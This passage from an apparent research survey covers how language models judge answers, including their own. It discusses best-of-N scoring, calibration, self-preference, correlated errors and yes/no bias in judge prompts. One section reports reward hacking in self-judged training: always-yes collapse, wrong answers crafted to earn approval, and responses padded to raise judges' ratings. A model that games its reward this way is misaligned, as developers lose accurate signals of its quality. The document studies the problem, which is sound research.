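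target at token t = 0.5 + (label − 0.5) × t ÷ T

T is the length of the solution. The target for a correct solution of 1,000 tokens rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.75 halfway and 1 at the end, while the target for a wrong one falls from 0.5 to 0.

The program scores every position in a single pass over the cached solution, where scoring each position separately would take thousands of passes. It puts a copy of the special token after each position and lets each copy attend only to itself and the solution up to that position. The scores are identical to those from separate passes.

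The researchers tested three models on AIME, with 128 solutions per problem. They discarded the lower-scoring half of the solutions and weighted the remaining votes by score. For comparison, they did the same with the yes probability from asking the model "Is the answer correct?":

| Model and exam | One attempt | Plain vote | Vote with yes probability | Vote with trained score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
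| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 60.3% | 75.4% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 46.7% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 44.4% | 46.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 19.3% | 28.4% | 32.7% | 33.9% | 57.0% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2024 | 51.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 83.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2025 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 42.6% | 49.6% | 68.8% |

On average, the trained score beat the plain vote by 5.1 points and the yes probability by 1.5. Each year's exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth about 3 points. But the trained score came first in all six rows, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

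Returning the single highest-scoring solution worked much less well. Even a trained judge gives some wrong solutions very high scores. The researchers reported results for this method on two of the models, and it was less accurate than a plain vote in three of the four cases. On the 2025 exam, Qwen3-4B was right 53.9% of the time with this method and 66.5% with the vote.

Scoring solutions before they are finished can save a lot of computation. In one test, the program dropped the lower-scoring half of the solutions after every 300 tokens until one remained. This needed only 254 scores per problem and cut the tokens generated by about 90%. With this method, Qwen3-4B solved 67.0% of the 2024 problems, better than with one attempt but far below the full vote.

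With straight-line targets, the judge learns to prefer solutions that look as if they will be short. At token 1,000, a correct solution that will end at token 2,000 has a target of 0.75, while one that will end at token 10,000 has a target of 0.55. This preference saves computation but may count against a longer correct solution.

### Why recalibration adds no information

Training a judge is more work than adjusting the scores it already gives. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether the extra work is worthwhile. Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions, and each answer was either shown or replaced with "I don't know", depending on its score. All the scores came from asking whether the answer was true or false, and all the methods judged the same answers.

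The simplest method used the untrained log-odds of "True" over "False", z, converted into a probability. The second recalibrated that probability by fitting two numbers, a and b, to 500 labelled answers:

recalibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The third first fitted the same kind of curve to 8,000 labelled answers, then recalibrated the result on the 500. The fourth used the 8,000 answers to train a LoRA adapter, which the researchers call a selector, and recalibrated its output in the same way.

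In the table, a lower Brier score is better. The last two columns average or pool results from two settings, where the program showed an answer only if its probability was above 0.65 in one and 0.85 in the other.

| Score | AUROC | Brier score | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.779 | 0.314 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Recalibrated on 500 labels | 0.779 | 0.189 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
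| Fitted to 8,000 labels, then recalibrated | 0.779 | 0.189 | 20.1% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 0.852 | 0.154 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibration made the probabilities much better calibrated but did not change the AUROC. Suppose one right answer and one wrong answer both have log-odds of 4, and a third answer has log-odds of 1. The untrained probabilities are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.73. With a at 0.5 and b at −1, they become 0.73, 0.73 and 0.38, so the first two answers are still tied and the third is still last.

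No other formula could break the tie either, because its only input is z. More labels improve the estimate of how often an answer with log-odds of 4 is right, but they can't help identify which of the two answers is right. Using 8,000 labels therefore gave no improvement over using 500. The selector uses the same labels to change how the model processes the question and the answer, so it can detect differences between the two answers that z doesn't reflect.

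This mattered most at the stricter threshold of 0.85. Only two of 2,000 answers passed using the recalibrated score, because even the model's highest scores weren't reliable enough. The selector accepted 20.9% of the answers, and 11.3% of those accepted were wrong.

Terven and colleagues tested the selector on one answer per question, so part of the improvement in AUROC may come from recognising hard questions, which doesn't help best-of-N choose among answers to the same question. The training data did include four answers to each question, so the selector could also have learned to tell correct answers to a question from incorrect ones.

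### Labels and new kinds of problem

All of these methods need training answers labeled right or wrong, and the labels can be poor even for simple questions. Terven and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched an accepted one exactly, apart from minor formatting. They then reviewed 150 responses by hand, with suggested labels from ChatGPT. Exact matching had marked 62 of these wrong, but the reviewer judged 40 of the 62 to be right. The responses weren't a random sample, so the overall error rate is unknown, but the selector was trained on the same kind of labels. In mathematics, a solution can also be labeled correct when it reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

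A larger model can supply the labels instead. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a 7B judge on 160,000 verdicts from a 72B model, on questions in subjects such as medicine and law. Both models saw a reference answer with each response. This makes judging much easier than finding a mistake unaided, but someone still has to write the references.

It's also uncertain how well a trained judge handles problems harder than those it was trained on. The judge from Zhang and colleagues improved results on competition problems after training only on school mathematics, but *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports limited transfer. A plain vote solved 42.9% of a set of hard problems. Weighting the vote with a 7B judge trained on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%. Adding hard problems to the judge's training raised it to 53.4%,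 so the first judge achieved less than a third of the second's gain over the plain vote. An untrained 32B judge reached 47.3%, which suggests that the right training examples mattered more than size.

Moving to a different subject can be harder still. When Yang and colleagues trained their end-of-answer score on questions from many fields, its balanced accuracy during training was only 65–70%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The researchers suggest that the model was already weaker in these fields and that the small model that supplied the labels made many mistakes.

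The selector from Terven and colleagues kept some of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648 for the untrained score. But its probabilities were no longer accurate. Of the answers it rated above 0.85, 34% were wrong by exact matching, when fewer than 15% should have been. Because the scoring rule penalised wrong answers, never answering would have scored better than relying on the selector. A judge may therefore still be useful for ranking candidates in a new field when its probabilities are too unreliable for deciding whether to answer.

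### When the verdict becomes the reward

A developer without labels could reward a model for answers that the model itself judges correct, but the model can then increase its reward without getting better at answering. Suppose it answers 40% of questions correctly and gives a yes probability of 0.8 to right answers and 0.5 to wrong ones. If the reward is the yes probability, it averages 0.62. Answering 60% of questions correctly would raise the average to 0.68, but giving every answer a yes probability of 1 would raise it to 1.

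*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the second outcome always-yes collapse. The model solves and judges with the same weights, so nothing in the training favours better answers over more generous verdicts. In an experiment with no safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps, to well below where it had started.

The model can also learn to write wrong answers that get a "yes". In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), self-judged training at first improved reasoning considerably. Much later in the same run, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the drop.

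Creative writing has no answer key to reveal the problem. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verdicts put stray non-English tokens into their stories. In one story, a string of symbols appears where the name of a reporter's employer should be.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that training can tolerate a judge's mistakes. But in its experiments, responses to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000, and by the end many were unfinished. This happened with every judge in that part of the study. The measurements don't show whether the extra text was useful or only raised the judges' ratings.

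A few real labels can prevent the worst of this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the prompts was enough to stop the collapse. Yang and colleagues used an answer key throughout, and the model's own score made up only a tenth of the training signal. They left out the score for general questions, which was less reliable, because including it made the model worse.

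## Why a model accepts its own mistakes

Without special training as a judge, a model checks an answer with the same knowledge and habits that produced it. If these led it to a wrong answer, they can also lead it to approve that answer.

### Slips and false beliefs

Some mistakes are slips that the model wouldn't usually make. Suppose it works out correctly that Tim pays $26 for his new subscriptions, then writes $60 − $26 = $36. The model gets the subtraction right in most of its other attempts and will get it right in most checks too, so a check has a good chance of catching the error.

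A false belief is wrong information, or a wrong method, that the model uses almost every time. Asked which country has the most time zones, a model may answer Russia, which has eleven. The right answer is France, which has twelve because of its overseas territories. When the model checks "Russia", it recalls the same eleven time zones and answers yes. If another sampled answer were "France", the model would probably reject it, so its verdicts would rank the wrong answer above the right one.

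The same thing happens when a judge checks an answer by solving the problem again. The model that answers $42 to Tim's problem half the time and the correct $34 a fifth of the time will accept a $42 candidate in 50% of such checks and a $34 candidate in 20%. Averaged over many checks, the scores rank the answers as a majority vote would, so $42 wins. To do better than the vote, the judge has to find something in the candidate that a new attempt wouldn't reveal, such as a line that doesn't follow from the one before.

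It is hard to say how many of a model's mistakes are slips rather than false beliefs. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made and not corrected, then showed each one to the same model as if a user had written it. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, which is a minimum for the share they had the knowledge to catch. The rest may be false beliefs, but the prompts didn't ask for a verdict, and the models might have caught more if asked directly.

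### Judging oneself, one's family and strangers

Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, also made the broadest comparison of self-verification with cross-verification. They used 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks: school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic formulas, matrix multiplication, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. Each judge checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in different families. It reasoned first, then wrote "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt described every answer as a student's and did not identify the judge's own.

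Answers improved least when a model judged its own and most when it judged those of other model families. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were no better at improving their own answers. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers than weaker solvers did when judging themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share when judging other families. A judge's overall accuracy can hide this, because a strong solver's answers are mostly right, so a judge that accepts nearly all of them will score well.

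Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions are. They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, and scored similarity by how closely the two models' lists matched on average. Across 132 pairs of different models, judges accepted more wrong answers from writers whose solutions resembled their own. When the judge and writer came from different model families, the verifier gain also fell clearly as similarity rose.

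These comparisons don't hold the writer's ability fixed, which makes self-verification look worse than it is. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong writer's answers, while the writers from other families include much weaker models. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 25 points if the writer is right half the time, but by only 6 points if the writer is right 90% of the time. Strong writers' mistakes are probably also harder to spot. When Song and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed the writer, the gain shrank as the writer became more capable.

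### Models that already check themselves

The two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from self-verification. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already fixed the mistakes it can recognise, another check will find few more.

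A model that corrects mistakes while solving can have a higher false-positive rate when it later judges its answers. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 60 of them slips and 40 false beliefs, and a check catches 80% of the slips and 5% of the false beliefs. If the model uses this check only to judge its finished answers, it accepts 12 slips and 38 false beliefs, a false-positive rate of 50%. If it also runs the check while solving and corrects what it finds, only those 50 mistakes remain to be judged. A second check with the same catch rates accepts 38.5 of them on average, or 77%. The model has become a better solver but appears to be a worse judge, although its ability to check hasn't changed.

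Phrase counts are indirect evidence, since a model can write "wait" without fixing anything, and the four families differ in other ways. Comparing models before and after post-training gives a closer comparison. Post-training is the stage that teaches a text predictor to follow instructions and, in these families, to reason. In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, it made models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification, but gain more from judging other families' answers. That fits the explanation, but here too the models had become stronger at writing answers as well as judging them.

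Song and colleagues had found that self-verification pays off more as models grow, which seems to contradict this. They used only base models, without any later training in reasoning. Such models rarely check themselves unprompted, so a separate check still has slips to find. The two studies also measured gains differently. Song and colleagues computed a relative gain for each question and averaged the results:

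relative gain = (accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers) ÷ (1 − accuracy of all answers)

An improvement from 90% to 95% counts as 0.5 on this scale, and one from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. When the judge reasoned and gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gain grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The gain in percentage points, which is closer to what Lu and colleagues measured, showed no such trend.

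Another experiment by Song and colleagues supports the idea that training can use up the benefit of self-verification. They repeatedly trained four Qwen-1.5 models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the answers each model had approved. After two or three rounds, the gain from further checking was close to zero for all four. Coverage with many attempts had also fallen, so the models were reaching some rare correct answers less often. The parallel with reasoning training isn't exact, because that training normally relies on an answer key instead of the model's own verdicts.

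### Do models favour their own text?

A simpler explanation would be that models are biased toward their own answers and rate them higher regardless of content. In best-of-N, if every candidate received the same bonus, their order wouldn't change. But the bonus would still let more wrong answers past a fixed threshold and distort any comparison with another model's candidates.

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers have to separate such a preference from answer quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with known answers. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, preferred its own answer 55% of the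 time. When only one of the two answers was right and the judge chose its own, that choice was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

The 86% looks like strong favouritism, but a model that can't solve a problem may also be fooled by anyone else's wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. They then compared the probability that the judge voted for each one over the correct answer:

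excess = p(vote for own wrong answer) − p(vote for another model's wrong answer)

The table gives some of their results. The middle column is an average probability, so it can't be compared directly with the 86%, which is a share of final choices.

| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 | 73 |
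| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, programming | 15.3% | 0.5 | 56 |

Across nine datasets, the judges' general difficulty with the questions explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. With that difficulty accounted for, about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, especially among larger Qwen2.5 models and on general knowledge. The conclusions were similar when the comparison included only cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer.

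So a model accepts its own mistakes mainly because it judges answers poorly on questions it gets wrong, as one would expect if false beliefs are the main cause. But the experiment always paired the wrong answer with a correct one, and a model that sees only one answer might judge it differently.

Reasoning before the verdict may help a model recognize wrong answers in general more than it reduces the model's bias toward its own. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that long reasoning helped most. When Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes for other models' wrong answers, the benefit was inconsistent, and the Qwen models' excess votes for their own wrong answers often went up.

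A label saying who wrote an answer can bias a judge even when the text itself doesn't. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections in a task with no right answer, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A verification prompt should therefore leave out phrases like "your answer".

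Newer models still favor their own answers to some extent. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where each judge ranked its own answer in medical question answering with where outside judges ranked it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, including the Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest. The two GPT models showed the most self-preference. But the outside judges were also language models, and agreement with them is a weaker standard than correctness.

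### The same conversation or a fresh one

If the user appends the verification question to the original conversation, the chat format marks the candidate answer as the model's own text. Asking the question in a fresh prompt removes that cue.

Tsui measured how much the cue matters by putting the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. For example, the text "The answer is 3" follows the question of what 1 + 1 is. In the user's message, the model corrected it. In its own turn, it stopped without a correction. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

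blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in the model's turn ÷ success after the same error in the user's turn)

A model overcomes an error if it still reaches the right final answer. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without reasoning training, so for every 100 errors they overcame in a user's message, they overcame only about 36 in their own text. In reasoning models it was close to zero or negative, meaning they overcame their own errors about as often as a user's, or more often. Training data is the likely cause of the blind spot. A typical example used to train assistants contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that introduce a correction, while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens.

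The problem is probably smaller for self-verification than the blind spot suggests. Tsui let the model continue from its error, whereas in self-verification the model is told to look again. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also reports that telling judges an answer was their own had a weaker and less consistent effect in question answering than in its other tests.

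A direct comparison of the two kinds of conversation found little difference. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026; not the Song who wrote *Mind the Gap*) planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). In either the original conversation or a new one, the same model then looked for the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one, was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The new conversation also left out the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Song discarded one run because its records were unreliable.

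The experiment also provides little evidence about false beliefs, because the model hadn't made the planted errors itself. A new conversation can remove the label and the earlier reasoning, but not a false belief stored in the model's weights. Starting a new conversation is still a sensible default for models without reasoning training when there is enough compute for the extra processing.

### Why the task matters

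Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and logic than in the other tasks, regardless of which model wrote the answers, although self-verification produced little gain in any task. The logic task, 3SAT, is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula such as "(a or not b or c) and (b or not c or d)". As with Sudoku, the judge can check an answer without searching, by putting in the values and looking for at least one true term in each bracket.

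Matrix multiplication, one of the tasks with smaller gains, has no such shortcut, because checking a product by hand mostly means multiplying the matrices again. The same is true of questions about common sense, science and society, and of the trivia questions on which Song and colleagues found almost no gain.

Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise some facts they can't recall, so a model's verdicts may still help on some factual questions. At the acceptance and rejection rates they measured for GPT 5.4 on old basketball scores, a judge would accept the right score and reject a wrong one about 70% of the time, and accept the wrong score and reject the right one 2.4% of the time. Settling the remaining cases by coin toss would give 84% accuracy, compared with 50% when the model had to recall the score. This estimate assumes that the two verdicts are independent, and it uses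 the researchers' false scores instead of the model's own wrong answers.

Other results from the same work suggest that a model's own errors would be harder to reject. The researchers trained models on an invented fact, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and later on a changed version of it. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model's own wrong answers are likely to be near misses of this kind.

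More reasoning left the overall accuracy of verdicts on facts about the same, and it made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false statements. A model can work out a missing number in a Sudoku by reasoning, but not a basketball score that it never learned.

### Correcting right answers into wrong ones

Self-verification can also fail by rejecting correct answers, which does the most damage when the model rewrites whatever it rejects. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model judged whether its own answer was correct. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first wrong step and continued from the step before it.

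| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One negative verdict | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Majority of nine verdicts | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine verdicts negative | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The last two columns are shares of the answers that were initially right or initially wrong, so the overall effect depends on the model's starting accuracy. With one verdict, a model that starts at 60% accuracy changes 6.5 right answers to wrong ones per hundred questions and corrects 2.5 wrong ones. The procedure lowers accuracy for any model that starts above about 36%. Taking nine verdicts didn't solve the problem, because it mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

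The same verdicts could still help choose among candidates. A single check accepted 66.9% of the right answers and 31.7% of the wrong ones, so acceptance roughly doubles the odds that an answer is right. In best-of-N, a low score for a correct candidate does no harm if another correct one scores higher, and selection never rewrites the candidates. Samanta and colleagues got a net improvement in a similar way, by reverting to the first answer unless the model ended by accepting a revision.

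*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a related experiment in which one model answered, a reviewer accepted or rejected the answer, and the first model revised it. The model flagged more errors in its own work than any other reviewer did, which seems to contradict the finding that models accept their own mistakes. However, it also rejected 35% of the right answers, and its revisions brought no significant gain. The only significant gain came with a reviewer from another model family, which flagged fewer errors but needed only 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

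Self-review did little damage here only because the model usually kept the answers it had rejected. It wrongly rejected 18 right answers, then repeated 15 of them unchanged in the revision and got the other three wrong. If it had changed every answer it rejected, accuracy would have fallen below what it was without review.

### Using a different model as the judge

The main remedy is cross-verification, because a second model may not share the false belief. How much it helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge solves each question itself and accepts a candidate only if the answers match. Then:

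false-positive rate = p(judge is wrong when the writer is wrong) × p(same wrong answer when both are wrong)

If the judge model also gets half of the writer model's failed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the writer's wrong answers. When a model judges its own answers, both rates can be close to 100%, so it can accept nearly all of its mistakes.

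*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, random wrong choices would match a third of the time. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and the overstatement was especially large for models from their own family. They also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves. A weak judge may therefore reject the correct answers that only a stronger model could find.

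In Song's experiment with planted errors, one review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the outside reviewers, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

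Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on which of two responses people prefer. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two judges each erred 8% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases, so when one was wrong, the other would be wrong too about 60% of the time. Errors were about as closely correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

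The strongest available judge may thus add less than its accuracy suggests if the writer is also a leading model. Among the combinations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a mix of leading and open-weight models gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority vote. A developer with a few hundred labelled questions can count how many of the writer's wrong answers each possible judge accepts.

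## How wording, tokens and writing style distort the verdict

A judge can also misjudge a candidate for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. It may tend to answer "no" to any question, misread a negative in the prompt, or rate code too leniently because of a reassuring comment at the top. These errors are often easier to fix than those caused by incorrect knowledge, because the developer can change the question and how the candidate is presented.

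### Which way models lean

People who answer surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Since language models learn from human text, one might expect them to say "yes" too often. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o, on nine classification tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in five versions. For a contract clause, they were roughly:

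- What kind of clause is this, valid or void?
- Is this clause valid?
- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, the five models leaned toward "no". GPT-4o chose the second option in 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions but answered "no" 2,145 times when the same questions required a yes or no. Across the models, this increase ranged from 31% to 203%. The models showed no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

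The "disagree" questions don't fit well with Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the two should be "yes". By the English counts, the share was 49% for GPT-4o and 60–65% for the other four. The models' answers seem to have shifted away from the suggested classification rather than towards the word "no". The neutral question also named that classification first, which may have led the models to choose it more often there.

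Other tests show that the direction depends on the model. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found a moderate lean toward "no" in 12 open models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "might", mostly without letting them reason first. They measured the lean as:

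lean = accuracy when "yes" is right − accuracy when "no" is right

A model that always answers "yes" scores 1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. The scores were +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B, +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.60 for Granite 3.2-8B, a small model from IBM. A developer therefore has to measure how far their own judge leans toward "yes" or "no".

### When a lean changes the choice

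Suppose a model judges three answers to Tim's cable problem. The table shows invented log-odds of "yes" over "no", with the yes probability in brackets:

| Candidate | No lean | Constant lean of −1.5 | Lean that varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 (correct) | 1.2 (77%) | −0.3 (43%) | −0.3 (43%) |
| $42 | 0.4 (60%) | −1.1 (25%) | 0.2 (55%) |
| $30 | −0.8 (31%) | −2.3 (9%) | −2.3 (9%) |

The constant lean leaves the order unchanged, so best-of-N still returns $34. But a system that accepts answers above 50% would now reject all three. In the last column, the lean is only −0.2 for the $42 candidate, which moves it into first place. This could happen if, for example, its last phrase made "yes" a more natural next word.

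A lean toward yes or no has the most effect when the model's yes probability is near 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a yes probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.6%. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The lean was large when a model was close to a tie and disappeared when it strongly favored one option. A developer who tests only on easy candidates may therefore miss a lean that affects verdicts on hard ones.

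### Asking in both directions

One remedy is to ask both whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, then combine the two log-odds of "yes" over "no":

score = (log-odds for "Is the answer correct?" − log-odds for "Is the answer incorrect?") ÷ 2

A pull toward the word "yes" raises both log-odds, so it cancels in the subtraction. With invented numbers:

| Candidate | "Correct?" | "Incorrect?" | Score | Lean toward "yes" |
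|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 (correct) | 0.4 | −1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| $42 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first question alone would favour $42. But the model also leans toward "yes" when asked whether $42 is incorrect, so its first "yes" is weak evidence that $42 is correct. The combined score is higher for $34 (1.0) than for $42 (0.2). The last column averages the two log-odds to estimate the model's lean toward "yes" for each candidate.

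The second question adds little computation if it comes after the candidate. In the earlier example with 32 candidates and fresh prompts, it adds 640 tokens to 15,940, or 4%.

Huang provides some evidence that averaging over both directions works. The models' averaged answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with decisions that they stated in their own words. The dilemmas have no right answers, so this is evidence that the answers are consistent but doesn't show whether they are accurate.

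The order of the options in the prompt also affects the verdict. With "yes" listed first and reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lean of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from favoring the word "no" and −0.21 from favoring the last option. The Gemini models favored the first option instead. Each prompt that ends in "(Yes/No)" should therefore have a second version that ends in "(No/Yes)", which makes four prompts per candidate.

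Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters doesn't reliably remove a model's lean toward one answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no lean with "yes" and "no" (−0.08), but with A and B it favoured the affirmative option by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. That lean fell to 0.22 with more reasoning. In other models, reasoning reduced some leans but not others.

A judge that compares two candidates needs a similar correction for their order. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked models to choose between two sentences, labelled 1 and 2, and averaged the log-odds over both orders. Suppose a judge prefers the first candidate by 1.5 log-odds when A comes first and by 0.9 when B comes first. The average preference for A is (1.5 − 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.3, whereas a single comparison would have picked whichever candidate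 came first.

### Reversed questions can go wrong

Models are worse at answering reversed questions. In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, average accuracy was 69.9% for questions that began "Is it correct that" and 56.0% for those that began "Is it incorrect that". The reversed half of a both-directions score is therefore less reliable. If the model's lean toward yes or no is nearly constant across candidates, averaging in that half could make the ranking worse, so it's worth comparing the both-directions score with the single-question score on labelled candidates.

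The exact form of the negative makes an even larger difference. The next table compares "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in otherwise identical questions:

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" | Accuracy, "not correct" | Share of "yes", "incorrect" | Share of "yes", "not correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
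| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 26.3% | 37.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Of the 29 models, 25 did better when the reversed question used "incorrect" rather than "not correct". "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, so a "yes" may mean that the statement is correct. In that case, the original and reversed questions measure the same thing, and subtracting one result from the other would cancel the verdict as well as the model's lean toward "yes" or "no".

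Leading questions have a milder effect. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) found that many models say "yes" more often when the question seeks agreement, and that replacing a word with its antonym is especially likely to make answers inconsistent. In Braun's English tests, all five models said "yes" more often to "Don't you agree?" than to "Do you agree?", by 6% to 19%.

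Even a neutral rewording can matter, as Phalod's prompt comparison showed. Averaging the log-odds over several paraphrases reduces these effects, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the paraphrases share. Every candidate should get the same paraphrases. The evidence for averaging is thinner. *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering* cites a 2025 result by Lauriola and colleagues that evaluating several paraphrases together can improve accuracy, but that result concerns answering questions, not choosing among candidates.

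### Subtracting a baseline

Another way to remove a lean is to measure it on an input with no content. The program puts "N/A" where the candidate should be and reads the log-odds. Any preference for "yes" or "no" must then come from the rest of the prompt, so the program subtracts it:

corrected log-odds = log-odds for the candidate − log-odds for "N/A"

If "N/A" scores −1.5, the correct candidate's −0.3 becomes 1.2, as it was without the lean.

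Bhatt and Ivanova tested a content-free correction against their own method, which takes the baseline from 100 labelled questions. They average the log-probability of each answer word over those questions and subtract the averages. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the change in percentage points:

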